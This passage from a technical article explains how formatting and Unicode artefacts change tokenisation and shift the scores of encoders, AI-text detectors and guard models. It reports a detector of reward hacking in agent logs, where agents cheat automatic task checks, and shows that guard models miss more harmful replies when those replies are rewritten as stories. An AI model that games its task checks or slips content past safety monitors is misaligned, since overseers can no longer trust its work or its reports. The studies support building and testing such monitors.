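| é as e plus U+0301 | different tokens | no change | "café's" becomes cafe, the accent with the apostrophe, and s |
| Space before "The" | no change | no change | "The" with a leading space is a different token |
| Two spaces after "first" | no change | no change | one extra token |
| Line break before "wasn't" | no change | no change | the line break is a token, and "wasn" loses its leading space |
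| U+202F before "refund" | no change | no change | U+202F becomes a separate piece, and "refund" loses its leading space |
| Curly apostrophes | different tokens | different tokens | 's and 't each become two pieces |
| Ligature U+FB01 in "first" | different tokens or unknown | no change | different tokens |
| "refund" split as "re-" and "fund" by a line break | re, -, fund | different tokens | re, -, line break, fund |
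| Flag emoji added | unknown token | unknown token | tokens for its bytes |

Leading spaces explain several entries in the GPT-2 column. GPT-2 attaches an ordinary space to the word that follows it, so "refund" with a space in front and "refund" without one are different vocabulary entries. An unusual space or a line break doesn't attach to the next word, so replacing an ordinary space with one of these changes the word's token as well as the space. WordPiece discards spaces and instead marks the pieces that continue a word. SentencePiece marks the start of each word with a visible symbol and usually adds that symbol to the first word too.

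The decomposed é in "café's" looks the same as the single-character é, but GPT-2's pre-tokeniser cuts the word before the combining accent, which it doesn't count as a letter. It then groups the accent with the apostrophe, because neither is a letter, a digit or a space. The exception that normally keeps 's together therefore doesn't apply, and the s is left on its own.

None of the three tokenisers repairs a hyphenated word or text read in the wrong encoding. XGLM's tokens change least because its tokeniser applies NFKC normalisation and collapses whitespace, which removes most of the differences.

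### TokSuite's comparison of fourteen models

These rules determine which texts become different inputs, but measuring how much the difference affects a model requires an experiment. Published models are hard to compare because they also differ in size, training text and training time. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained 14 language models of about one billion parameters each, changing only the tokeniser and keeping the architecture, starting values and document order the same. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, with 40 billion in English and 15 billion each in Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish.

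The test consists of multiple-choice completions such as "The capital of France is", followed by Paris, London, Berlin or Rome. Altıntaş and colleagues chose 40 simple questions that most of the models answered correctly, and native speakers translated them into the other four languages and wrote altered versions. With additional questions in mathematics and science, the test has 4,941 items. The measure is the relative drop in accuracy:

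drop = (accuracy on unaltered questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on unaltered questions

The table gives results for the changes closest to channel artefacts. Drops are relative, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.72 is a drop of 0.20. A negative value means that the model did better on the altered questions. The names refer to the tokenisers, so "GPT-4o" means the small model trained with GPT-4o's tokeniser.

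| Change | Language | Average drop | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width letters, as in East Asian typesetting | English | 0.57 | 0.07 (XGLM) | 0.73 (Tekken, mBERT) |
| Zero-width characters | Farsi | 0.24 | 0.09 (mBERT) | 0.38 (Qwen-3) |
| Zero-width characters | Chinese | −0.01 | −0.14 (Aya) | 0.13 (GPT-2) |
| OCR errors | Chinese | 0.24 | 0.10 (Comma) | 0.40 (GPT-4o) |
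| OCR errors | English | 0.16 | 0.10 (TokenMonster, Llama-3.2) | 0.20 (Tekken, Phi-3, mBERT) |
| Spaces removed | English | 0.17 | 0.12 (Tekken) | 0.24 (mBERT) |
| Lookalike letters from another alphabet | English | 0.11 | 0.03 (Phi-3, XGLM) | 0.28 (Aya) |
| Capital letters | English | 0.14 | −0.03 (TokenMonster) | 0.32 (XGLM) |
| Lower case | English | 0.07 | 0.00 (GPT-4o) | 0.11 (Phi-3, Llama-3.2, XGLM) |

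The result is clearest for full-width letters, which XGLM's normaliser converts to ordinary letters before the model receives them. XGLM's drop was 0.07, while every other tokeniser had a drop of at least 0.51. The results were similar for superscripts and subscripts, with a drop of 0.08 for XGLM and at least 0.58 for the others.

Removing characters helps less when they carry meaning. mBERT and XGLM both remove or replace zero-width characters, but their drops in Farsi were 0.09 and 0.19. Farsi spelling uses some of these characters to control how letters join, so removing them can make correctly spelled words wrong.

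A few extra symbols in scientific notation can change whether a model answers correctly. Altıntaş and colleagues asked what the unit m^3 measures and wrote it in four ways. All 14 models answered correctly when the unit was plain text, eight when it was surrounded by dollar signs, as in the typesetting language LaTeX, and only two when the exponent also had braces. These counts come from a single question, so they are only an illustration. Across all the LaTeX items, the average drop was 0.22.

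Noise such as typing errors, OCR errors and lost spaces caused an average drop of 0.15 in English and 0.21 in the other languages. Altıntaş and colleagues attribute the gap to errors breaking words into unfamiliar units, which does more harm in languages with complex word forms.

TokenMonster had the smallest average drop, 0.17, although its vocabulary has only 32,000 entries and its developers trained it on English alone. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that it does well because it gives a word nearly the same tokens with or without a capital letter or a leading space. TokenMonster also had the lowest accuracy on the unaltered questions, 0.76 against an average of 0.84, so an operator who chose it for its stability would start with a weaker model.

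The other 13 tokenisers had average drops between 0.22 and 0.27, which are too close together to rank firmly. Three models with the Llama-3.2 tokeniser and different random starting values had drops of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. Single entries in the table are even less certain, because the English part of the test has only about 28 items per type of change, so one more wrong answer lowers accuracy for that type by more than three percentage points.

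Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokeniser matters more for robustness than the size of the model or the length of its training. Their figures support this for styled characters but less so for noise. When they trained models of 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters with the Llama-3.2 tokeniser, the drop for English noise shrank from 0.20 to 0.15 to 0.09. Across 20 published models, most trained for far longer, the average drop was 0.06 for English noise but 0.46 for styled Unicode characters. Typing errors are common in training text and styled letters are rare, which may explain the difference.

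The study's main limitation for classifiers is that its models completed short sentences in which one altered word could decide the answer, whereas a classifier often has a whole document to work with. Its accuracy figures also don't show how often altering the text changed a model's answer. Because the tokenisers differ in several ways at once, the results can't show which rule caused a given drop. The main exception is XGLM, whose tokeniser applies NFKC, which converts exactly the characters on which the other models failed.

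### The same characters in a different split

The same characters can also be divided into tokens in different ways. GPT-2 represents "the" as one token, 1169, but th (400) and e (68) spell the same word, as do t (83) and he (258). A BPE tokeniser always splits a given text the same way, which researchers call the canonical tokenisation, so a model trained on its output has never processed the other splits.

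If a program tokenises a text in parts and joins the results, a boundary inside "the" can leave "th" and "e" as separate tokens. Developers also sometimes remove entries from a trained model's vocabulary or replace its tokeniser to cover a new language, and the same text then splits differently.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three instruction-tuned models, meaning models trained further to follow instructions, on 20 English benchmarks. They divided the standard tokens of each prompt at random into smaller valid tokens, or split the whole prompt into single characters. The models kept most of their accuracy:

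- Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% with random splits and 90.8% with single characters.
- Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%.
- OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%.

Finer splits generally reduced performance more. There were also large differences between tasks that are not visible in the averages. BoolQ is one of the tasks closest to classification because it consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. On BoolQ, random splits lowered Llama's score by 19.2 percentage points and Qwen's by 5.0.

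The tolerance seems to come from instruction tuning. Models with only general pretraining produced misspelt and barely grammatical text after a prompt in single characters. Zheng and colleagues found that both kinds of model recover the meaning of such a prompt but treat it as misspelt. The pretrained models imitate the supposed errors, while the instruction-tuned ones answer normally. This explanation concerns how models write replies, and Zheng and colleagues didn't test encoders, so it may not carry over to an encoder trained to return scores.

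English is a favourable case. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the experiment in 27 languages on six tasks, using the same Llama model and two newer ones. With random splits, Llama lost 23.8% of its accuracy, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. When the text was split into single characters, the losses were 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9% respectively.

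As the splits became finer, accuracy in English stayed comparatively stable in all three models. Llama lost much of its accuracy in German, French and Portuguese. Qwen remained stable in French and Portuguese but declined more in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian. Languages whose words already take many tokens in the standard split were generally more sensitive. Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, out of the main comparison because Qwen's standard tokenisation already splits them almost into single characters.

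The position of the token boundaries matters in itself. Non-standard splits usually contain more tokens, which could explain the losses, but most of the loss remained when Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one task using only splits whose length was within 5% of the standard one.

They also tested the models' internal representations, the lists of numbers from which a classifier can compute its score. Given a sentence in one language, they searched for the translation with the most similar representation. Non-standard splits made the search less accurate in all three models. Accuracy fell most in widely used European languages and Thai, and less in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. This result is the closest to classification because the models didn't have to write an answer.

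Ghosh and Jyothi propose training on several splits of each example as a remedy, but their results give it limited support. They trained Qwen3-8B further on English questions, each in 30 versions with different splits. Accuracy averaged over all languages rose from 71.8% to 74.8% on random splits and from 78.3% to 81.8% on standard ones, so the gap between the two did not shrink.

Both studies changed nearly every token in the prompt, whereas a channel artefact usually changes a few tokens and also changes characters. The studies are therefore more useful as evidence that models depend on token boundaries than for predicting how far an artefact will move a score.

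### Length limits and chunks

Artefacts can also change a classifier's input by making the text longer, because many systems discard whatever exceeds the model's token limit, usually from the end. BERT and RoBERTa accept at most 512 tokens, including the start and end markers, which leaves 510 for the text. At mBERT's average of 1.54 tokens per word over TokSuite's five languages, that is about 330 words.

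Suppose a customer's complaint fills 40 lines of an email, with 12 tokens on each line. The text has 480 tokens, which fits within the 510-token limit. A mail program then puts line breaks between the lines, which adds 39 characters. RoBERTa's tokeniser keeps each line break as a token, so the text grows to 519 tokens and the last nine are cut off. If someone replies and the program puts a > before every line, that adds another 40 tokens. The table compares RoBERTa with mBERT, which collapses the line breaks. For simplicity, it assumes that both tokenisers need 480 tokens for the original and one token for each >.

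| Version of the email | RoBERTa: text tokens | RoBERTa: tokens lost | mBERT: text tokens | mBERT: tokens lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No line breaks | 480 | 0 | 480 | 0 |
| Line breaks between lines | 519 | 9 | 480 | 0 |
| Line breaks and > before each line | 559 | 49 | 520 | 10 |

In the quoted version, RoBERTa's input is missing the last three lines and part of the line before. If the customer asks for a refund only in the closing sentence, the model receives that request from the typed email but not from the quoted one. The score may change considerably, although each added character has little effect on its own. A 100-token email would lose nothing in any of these versions.

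Systems for longer documents often cut the token sequence into chunks, score each chunk and combine the scores, for example by taking the highest. Added tokens change where every later chunk boundary falls in the text. Suppose the first chunk holds 510 tokens and the sentence that should trigger a flag occupies tokens 481 to 505. If a PDF export adds 19 line breaks before the sentence, and each becomes one token, the sentence moves to positions 500 to 524. It is now split, with 11 tokens in the first chunk and 14 in the second.

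Overlapping chunks reduce this problem. If each chunk repeats at least the last 25 tokens of the one before, a 25-token sentence always appears whole in at least one chunk. The text around it still differs because the boundaries have moved. A larger overlap also means more chunks to score.

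## How changed tokens become a changed score

Once an artefact has changed the tokens, its effect on the score depends on how the classifier combines them. A trained encoder condenses the whole text into one list of numbers, a likelihood-based detector averages a probability over all tokens, and a guard model predicts the first word of its answer. A stray line break can therefore shift one classifier's score and barely affect another's.

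### Trained encoders

An encoder first looks up a vector (a list of several hundred numbers) for each token. Its layers then recompute every token's vector using the vectors of the other tokens, so a stray token also changes the vectors of the words around it. After the last layer, the encoder reduces all these vectors to a single one, v, in a step called pooling. Some encoders use the vector at the start marker, and others average the vectors of all tokens.

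The final step multiplies each number in v by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the resulting logit z into a score:

z = w · v + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A simplified encoder shows why short texts are the most sensitive. Suppose that it averages the token vectors, that b is zero and that tokens don't influence each other. Each token then makes its own contribution to the logit, and the logit is the mean of these contributions. If a text has n tokens with a mean contribution m, and an artefact adds k tokens that each contribute c, the logit changes by

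k × (c − m) / (n + k)

The table uses invented figures. The tokens of the original text contribute 0.6 on average, which gives a score of 0.646. Each stray token contributes −3.

| Length of text | Score without artefact | One stray token in the text | One stray token per 12 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tokens | 0.646 | 0.580 | 0.580 |
| 120 tokens | 0.646 | 0.639 | 0.580 |
| 480 tokens | 0.646 | 0.644 | 0.580 |

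With a threshold of 0.6, one stray token changes the decision only for the shortest text, so longer texts are less sensitive to a single zero-width character or lost accent. Artefacts that occur on every line, such as line wrapping or a > before each line in an email with 12 tokens per line, affect long texts as much as short ones because the number of stray tokens grows with the length.

In practice, a stray token can also change how the encoder represents its neighbours, which may matter more than the token's own contribution. Encoders that pool at the start marker don't take a simple average, but each token's influence on that marker still usually shrinks as the text gets longer. The short phrase in the spaCy example fits this pattern.

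Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, tested an encoder with average pooling on much longer texts, the logs of AI agents working on command-line tasks. They used it to estimate whether an agent had cheated by exploiting a flaw in the task's automatic check (reward hacking). The encoder has about 14 million parameters and accepts up to 4,096 tokens. It averages the token vectors and reduces the result to 128 numbers. A logistic regression then applies the two formulas above to these numbers.

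The logs contain markup that labels each step as a command or an observation and separates the steps. Belenky and colleagues changed this markup in the 690 test logs without retraining the encoder. They measured the result by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen log with cheating gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

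| Change to the markup | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9467 |
| Labels removed | 0.9433 |
| Separators removed | 0.9468 |
| Labels and separators removed | 0.9433 |
| Same label on every step | 0.9414 |
| Labels shuffled | 0.9455 |

The largest loss in AUC was 0.005, so this classifier hardly needs the markup to rank the logs. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that any change in formatting makes a classifier unreliable. The classifier does need the wording, because the AUC fell to 0.6213 when Belenky and colleagues removed the agents' written reasoning and kept only the commands and their output.

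The AUC doesn't show whether the decisions stayed the same, because it depends only on the order of the scores and every test log received the same kind of change. If removing the labels had lowered every logit by 0.5, the AUC would still be 0.9467, but a log with a score of 0.55 would have dropped to 0.43, below a threshold of 0.5. Belenky and colleagues don't report how often the altered logs crossed a fixed threshold.

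They also studied lost content, which can result from extraction errors and length limits. On a subset of 442 logs, deleting one random step lowered the AUC only from 0.9650 to 0.9624, and deleting five lowered it to 0.9339. Deleting the single most influential step lowered it to 0.9158. In a sample of logs, the influential steps tended to come early, with the first fifth of the steps accounting for about 54% of the total influence in the logs with cheating. Cutting the end of such a log would therefore usually do less harm than cutting the start, though in other kinds of text the decisive passage may come later, as in the complaint whose last sentence asks for a refund.

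### How a threshold can fail while the ranking holds

Devalla, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *IndicDetect*, report a test in which the AUC and the decisions did diverge. They compared eight AI-text detectors on Hindi, Telugu and Tamil texts. The human-written texts were news, academic writing, creative writing and film reviews, and the machine-written counterparts came from GPT-4.1, Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. They used clean texts to train the detectors that need training, then tested all eight on altered texts, including some with changed spacing between words.

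Two of the trained detectors were versions of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder. On the Tamil texts, the alteration lowered the larger version's AUC only from 99.99 to 99.97 (on a scale of 0 to 100), but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall at a particular threshold, fell from 94.15 to 71.68. The detector still ranked almost every machine-written text above almost every human one, but the threshold no longer lay between the two groups.

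The choice of threshold is a plausible explanation. Devalla and colleagues picked it using only 20 validation texts per class. If a detector separates those 40 texts perfectly, every threshold in the gap between the two groups classifies them equally well, and the chosen one may lie very close to one group. A small drift in the scores can then push many texts across the threshold, which an operator who monitors only the AUC would not notice.

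The extra spaces may not have caused the fall in F1, though. XLM-RoBERTa uses a SentencePiece-family tokeniser, which normally merges repeated spaces, so adding a space to an existing gap shouldn't change the tokens. The Telugu results fit this, since each of the two encoders had the same AUC and F1 with extra spaces as with added paragraph breaks. But in Tamil, the larger encoder's F1 was 71.68 with extra spaces and 83.58 with paragraph breaks. The paper's main text mentions inserted and deleted spaces, affecting about 20%, while its appendix describes only adding a space to randomly chosen gaps. Deleting spaces would join words and change the tokens, which might explain the Tamil result, as might differences between the samples of test texts.

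The same encoder's F1 barely changed in the other two languages, going from 97.68 to 98.40 in Telugu and from 96.02 to 95.38 in Hindi. The Tamil case is best treated as an example of how a threshold can fail, because it can't show how much spaces harm encoders.

### Likelihood-based detectors

The simplest likelihood-based detector runs a reference language model over the text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it. The detector looks up the probability of the token that actually follows, takes its logarithm and averages over the n tokens:

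L(x) = (1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

L is always zero or negative, unlike the scores between 0 and 1 that most classifiers return. Language models tend to generate tokens to which other language models assign high probability, so the detector flags a text as machine-written when L is above a threshold.

A few improbable tokens can lower this mean considerably. Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine-written text of 60 tokens has a mean of −2.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.14 per token, and that the threshold is −2.2. A copy-paste step then adds three zero-width characters in the middle of sentences. The reference model hardly ever expects such a character there, so each one has a log-probability of −10, or about 1 in 22,000. The interruption also makes the following word harder to predict and lowers its log-probability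 by 2. The new mean is

(60 × (−2.0) + 3 × (−10) + 3 × (−2)) / 63 = −156 / 63 ≈ −2.48

The detector no longer flags the text. If the text had 600 tokens, the same three characters would lower the mean only to −2.05, and the detector would still flag it.

An artefact that occurs at regular intervals can have the opposite effect. The reference model predicts each token from everything before it, so after a few wrapped lines it can predict that another line break will follow at about the same distance. Consider the 480-token email from the previous section again, with 40 lines of 12 tokens, and suppose that its mean is −2.0. A mail program adds 39 line breaks. The first three have log-probabilities of −10, −6 and −3, and the other 36 have −0.2 each because the model now expects them. Provided that the words themselves stay as predictable as before, the mean becomes

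(480 × (−2.0) − 19 − 36 × 0.2) / 519 ≈ −1.90

The added tokens are on average more predictable than the words, so they raise the mean log-probability. Adding a > before each line raises it further, to about −1.78, if the first > has a log-probability of −8 and the others −0.05. With a threshold of −1.95, the detector would not flag the original email but would flag both the wrapped and the quoted versions, even if a person wrote every word. Invisible characters at regular intervals could cause false flags on human text in the same way.

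An artefact can raise or lower the score, depending on how probable it is under the reference model. Line breaks can also make the words after them less predictable, for example because GPT-2's tokeniser uses a different token for a word without a leading space. If each of the 39 breaks lowered the log-probability of the next word by 1, the mean in the example would be −1.98 instead of −1.90, and the wrapped email would stay below the threshold.

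Irregular artefacts don't become fully predictable. If a random fifth of the gaps between words contain an extra space, a model can learn the rate but not the positions. Even a model that learned the rate exactly would give each extra space a probability of 0.2 and each normal gap 0.8. In a text of 200 tokens with 100 gaps and a mean log-probability of −2.0, this alone would lower the mean to about −2.05. The mean would fall further with a model that adapts less well.

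Devalla and colleagues tested roughly this case. All five of their detectors that need no training used the language model Qwen-3-4B, whose tokeniser keeps extra spaces. One is the plain mean log-probability described above. Log-Rank uses each token's rank in the model's list of most probable tokens, and LRR combines this rank with the log-probability. Fast-DetectGPT compares the probability of the actual text with the probability the model would expect for its own choices. The fifth is Binoculars, the two-model detector introduced earlier.

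The table gives the AUC on a scale of 0 to 100, for clean texts and for texts with altered spacing.

| Detector | Telugu: clean | Telugu: spacing altered | Hindi: clean | Hindi: spacing altered | Tamil: clean | Tamil: spacing altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 84.90 | 71.88 | 75.57 | 67.63 | 80.35 | 67.61 |
| Log-Rank | 83.56 | 72.01 | 76.97 | 76.96 | 77.91 | 65.74 |
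| LRR | 55.13 | 63.63 | 77.68 | 77.65 | 47.13 | 46.75 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 83.47 | 65.28 | 61.84 | 61.84 | 84.11 | 74.93 |
| Binoculars | 86.22 | 56.63 | 76.04 | 76.03 | 89.92 | 81.30 |

The mean log-probability lost 8 to 13 points in each language. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars also lost accuracy in Telugu and Tamil, although they compare the text with the model's predictions. This makes sense because the comparison corrects for passages that are hard to predict in general, not for a stray space in a passage that is otherwise easy to predict. Binoculars dropped nearly to chance in Telugu but lost less than the mean log-probability in Tamil, so the results give no reason to prefer one of these designs for its stability.

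The Hindi column is doubtful. The alteration changed the AUC of four of the five detectors by no more than 0.03, while the mean log-probability fell by almost 8 points. Log-Rank and the mean log-probability use the same model's predictions for the same tokens, so it is hard to see how altered spacing could have changed one and left the other unchanged. Devalla and colleagues don't explain this, and a mix-up between clean and altered texts is possible.

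The falls in Telugu and Tamil are large enough to matter, but Devalla and colleagues altered only the machine-written texts. A real channel would add the same artefact to human texts too, so the scores of both groups would drift and the AUC might fall less. The share of machine-written texts that a fixed threshold misses could still rise just as much, because it doesn't depend on the human texts. The study also used texts of at least 400 tokens in languages whose words often take many tokens, so its figures can't be assumed to hold for English.

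Changing the layout between sentences had a smaller effect. According to the appendix, replacing the space between some sentences with two line breaks lowered the AUC of the mean log-probability from 84.90 to 83.04 in Telugu and from 80.35 to 75.34 in Tamil. A paragraph break after a full stop is common in ordinary text, so the reference model assigns it a higher probability than a double space in the middle of a sentence. A text also has far fewer gaps between sentences than between words.

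### Guard models and language-model judges

A guard model built from a chat model produces its answer one token at a time. At the position where the answer begins, it computes a logit for every entry in its vocabulary. If u is the logit for the word "unsafe" and s the logit for "safe", an operator can calculate a score by comparing only these two:

score = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

All the tokens before the answer, including those of the template and the safety policy, influence both logits. An artefact in the text therefore affects the score indirectly, and there is no simple rule, like the one for averages, for how much a single token counts. If u is 3.1 and s is 2.9, the score is 0.55 and the answer is "unsafe". If a changed line break then raises s to 3.2, the score falls to 0.475 and the answer becomes "safe".

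Some judges write a number instead of a label. In their comparison with the encoder for agent logs, Belenky and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and described four bands, from 0.0–0.1 up to 0.8–1.0. A score written as text can't drift by tiny amounts as a calculated probability can. Small changes in the input will probably leave it unchanged in most cases and occasionally move it by a visible step, such as from 0.4 to 0.5.

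Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested how a text's style affects such judges. They took 100 model replies from an existing safety dataset, 50 harmful and 50 safe, and had another language model rewrite each one as a bullet-point list, a formal news report and a story. People then labelled the rewritten texts without seeing the original labels. Their labels matched the originals for all the lists and stories and for 99% of the news reports, so the rewriting hardly changed how people judged the texts.

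Four open judges then classified the original and rewritten texts: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma, WildGuard, and the classifier from the safety benchmark HarmBench. Eiras and colleagues had the judges always choose the most probable token, so random sampling can't explain the differences. The table shows the judges' error rates converted to numbers of texts. In each cell, the first number is how many of the 50 harmful texts the judge passed as safe, and the second is how many of the 50 safe texts it flagged.

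| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 6 / 11 | 7 / 8 | 12 / 10 | 18 / 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 / 5 | 24 / 5 | 26 / 4 | 35 / 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 / 6 | 1 / 6 | 2 / 8 | 1 / 9 |
| WildGuard | 1 / 6 | 1 / 5 | 1 / 5 | 6 / 3 |

The story style had the largest effect. HarmBench's false-negative rate, the share of harmful texts it missed, rose by 0.24, from 0.12 to 0.36. ShieldGemma's rose by 0.20 and WildGuard's by 0.10. The bullet points changed no judge's false-negative rate by more than 0.02, which is one text, and the largest change in false flags was three texts.

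When HarmBench, ShieldGemma and WildGuard classified the stories, they missed more harmful texts but also flagged fewer safe ones, as if the scores of all texts had dropped. Llama Guard 3 moved slightly the other way. Accuracy shows only part of this change. WildGuard's accuracy fell only from 0.93 to 0.91, but at least eight of its 100 decisions changed, since it missed five more harmful texts and flagged three fewer safe ones. For HarmBench, at least 16 decisions changed while accuracy fell by 0.08. These counts are minimums because texts that changed in opposite directions within the same group cancel out in the totals.

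Rewriting a text as a story replaces its words, whereas a channel artefact normally leaves them alone, so most artefacts should have a smaller effect than the story style. Some could have a larger one, because a lost page or badly garbled text can remove the words that make a reply harmful. The bullet-point result is the most relevant to formatting and is reassuring, but the rewriting model also changed the wording to make the lists. With only 50 texts per group, a difference of one or two texts means little, but HarmBench's 12 additional misses are unlikely to be due to chance. Eiras and colleagues used judges from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently, especially if their developers have trained them to answer consistently across styles.

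Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, comes closer to a pure formatting test, although the experiment produced written documents rather than scores. In July 2024, Hardy used Khanmigo, an AI assistant for teachers, to write education plans for children with special needs. The teacher fills in four fields, and Hardy entered the same short phrases each time, such as "third grade math class" and "struggling in class". One field named the child's ethnic group, to test whether the plans differed between Black, Hispanic and White children.

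To get many plans for the same child, Hardy added zero, one or two spaces at the start or end of three of the fields. This gives 27 combinations, which matches the 27 plans collected for each group. Of the 81 plans, 69 remained after Hardy removed duplicates and six plans that ignored the request and dealt with sixth-grade reading. When the input was identical down to the spaces, the assistant returned an identical plan, so the spaces alone made the difference. This rules out the usual explanation for varied answers, that a chat model chooses its words partly at random.

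The plans differed in substance as well as wording. For example, only some recommended teaching in small groups or individually. Differences between the ethnic groups were also large, but these came from the name of the group and would need a separate explanation.

Such differences look bigger in a long document than they would in a classifier. The model chooses each word based on the words it has already written, so if an extra space changes one early choice, everything after it can change too. A guard model that answers with one word has no later words to change, and a space can change its answer only if the two logits were already close. A judge that explains its reasoning before giving a verdict may be more sensitive to spaces than one that answers straight away, because an early difference in the explanation could carry through to the verdict. Hardy didn't test this, and the experiment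 used one product at one point in time.

Hardy's study is mainly a meta-analysis of 890 published results on how well language models mark pupils' short answers. Models that only predict the next word, as GPT models do, agreed less with human markers than encoders did. Agreement tended to be best with medium-sized vocabularies. Hardy suggests that a small vocabulary breaks children's unusual spellings into too many pieces, while a large one contains rare tokens that the model has hardly seen in training. Text damaged in scanning could cause the same difficulty. The evidence for the effect of vocabulary size is weak, because the estimate only just differs from zero and vocabulary size is correlated with other differences between model families. Hardy therefore advises readers to rely on the direction of the estimates, not their size.

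## When a classifier learns formatting instead of content

A classifier can also learn to use artefacts to predict the label. If the training texts for each class came through a different channel, the traces left by the channel predict the label, and training tends to produce a classifier that relies on them. Such a classifier does well on test texts from the same channels but fails when the channels change.

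Suppose a company wants to separate complaints from praise. It takes 1,000 complaints from a mailbox, where 98% of the texts have line breaks in the middle of paragraphs, and 1,000 messages of praise from a web form, where 1% do. The rule "a line break means a complaint" is right for 980 complaints and 990 messages of praise, or 98.5% of the texts, even though it ignores the words. If the company later accepts complaints through the web form too, the rule will find about 1% of those complaints.

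### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on standard benchmarks but fails under other conditions. In one of their examples, a classifier detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. Line breaks can similarly reveal which source a text came from, and a classifier can use that to predict the text's label.

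Ordinary testing doesn't reveal a shortcut, because developers usually split one collection at random into training and test texts, so both parts contain the same traces. In the example above, the line-break rule and a rule that really recognises complaints would both pass. Developers would need texts from another source to tell them apart.

The words of a complaint also predict the label, so it isn't obvious that a classifier would rely on the line breaks instead. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on data in which several cues predicted the label equally well. The networks relied on the simple cues, such as colour, over the complex ones. Their explanation is that far more settings of a network's weights implement a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to find a simple rule. The experiment used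 images, but a line break is about as simple as a cue in text can be, so a text classifier may favour it for the same reason.

### Where the line breaks came from

In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy studied this kind of shortcut in the data that researchers use to train and compare AI-text detectors. They examined ten sets of English scientific texts from six published resources. Each set contained human-written texts and texts that language models wrote from a title or a prompt.

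Six of the ten sets derive from one collection, *M4* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2023). It includes human abstracts from a public corpus of arXiv papers and abstracts that language models, prompted through their APIs, wrote for the same titles. Two detector competitions reused and extended the data, *SemEval-2024 Task 8* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024) and *GenAI Content Detection Task 1* (Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2025) at the COLING 2025 conference.

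The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source. Their median line is 76 characters long, which fits the old 80-character convention. The models mostly returned unbroken blocks, with a median line of about 480 characters. In the M4 and SemEval sets, every human abstract contains a line break and a double space. Among the machine abstracts, 53.1% in M4 and 66.3% in SemEval contain a line break, but only 2.2% and 2.0% contain a double space. A one-line program that labels any abstract with a double space as human is therefore right about 99% of the time on the SemEval set.

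*M4* warned that repeated line breaks and bullet points could help detectors and discourage them from learning more general signals. In *M4GT-Bench*, an extended version of M4, Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2024) traced such artefacts in human texts to web crawling and PDF conversion, and reported removing the line breaks from the 13,000 human arXiv abstracts they had added. But Voznyuk and Grabovoy still found line breaks in all 15,498 human abstracts of the SemEval set. These are probably the same abstracts, since M4GT-Bench has 15,998 and the competition set aside 500 for development. The competition's files may not have included the cleaned versions.

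The COLING set is only partly better. Its human and machine abstracts have similar rates of double spaces (4.3% and 6.8%), but 90.6% of the human abstracts contain line breaks, compared with 26.3% of the machine ones.

### A classifier that ignores the words

To find out how much such differences give away, Voznyuk and Grabovoy built what they call a surface probe. It is a logistic regression, the same kind of weighted sum that an encoder uses in its last step, applied to 27 measurements of each text:

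- four of size, such as the number of words and the mean sentence length
- four of word use, such as the mean word length and the share of different words
- ten rates of punctuation marks per character
- four of formatting: the rates of line breaks, runs of whitespace, curly quotation marks and long dashes
- five others, including the rates of digits, capital letters and LaTeX commands

None of them records which words occur, so the probe can't classify texts by topic. Voznyuk and Grabovoy sampled up to 10,000 texts per class from each set, trained the probe on four fifths of them, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until each fifth had been used for testing.

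The table gives the results as macro-F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores. The "stripped" column gives the scores after every line break and run of spaces was turned into one space, and curly quotation marks and long dashes were replaced with plain ones. The next column gives the AUC for the four formatting measurements alone, and the last gives the macro-F1 of a classifier that uses only words and word pairs.

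| Set | Probe, original | Probe, stripped | Four formatting measurements (AUC) | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval arXiv abstracts | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.880 |
| M4 arXiv abstracts | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 | 0.917 |
| COLING arXiv abstracts | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 | 0.916 |
| M4 peer reviews | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.822 | 0.998 |
| SemEval peer reviews | 0.941 | 0.914 | 0.709 | 0.947 |
| COLING peer reviews | 0.854 | 0.839 | 0.708 | 0.967 |
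| IDMGSP paper introductions | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.785 | 0.961 |
| GPABench2 computer science abstracts | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.547 | 0.999 |
| GPABench2 physics abstracts | 0.935 | 0.934 | 0.524 | 0.999 |
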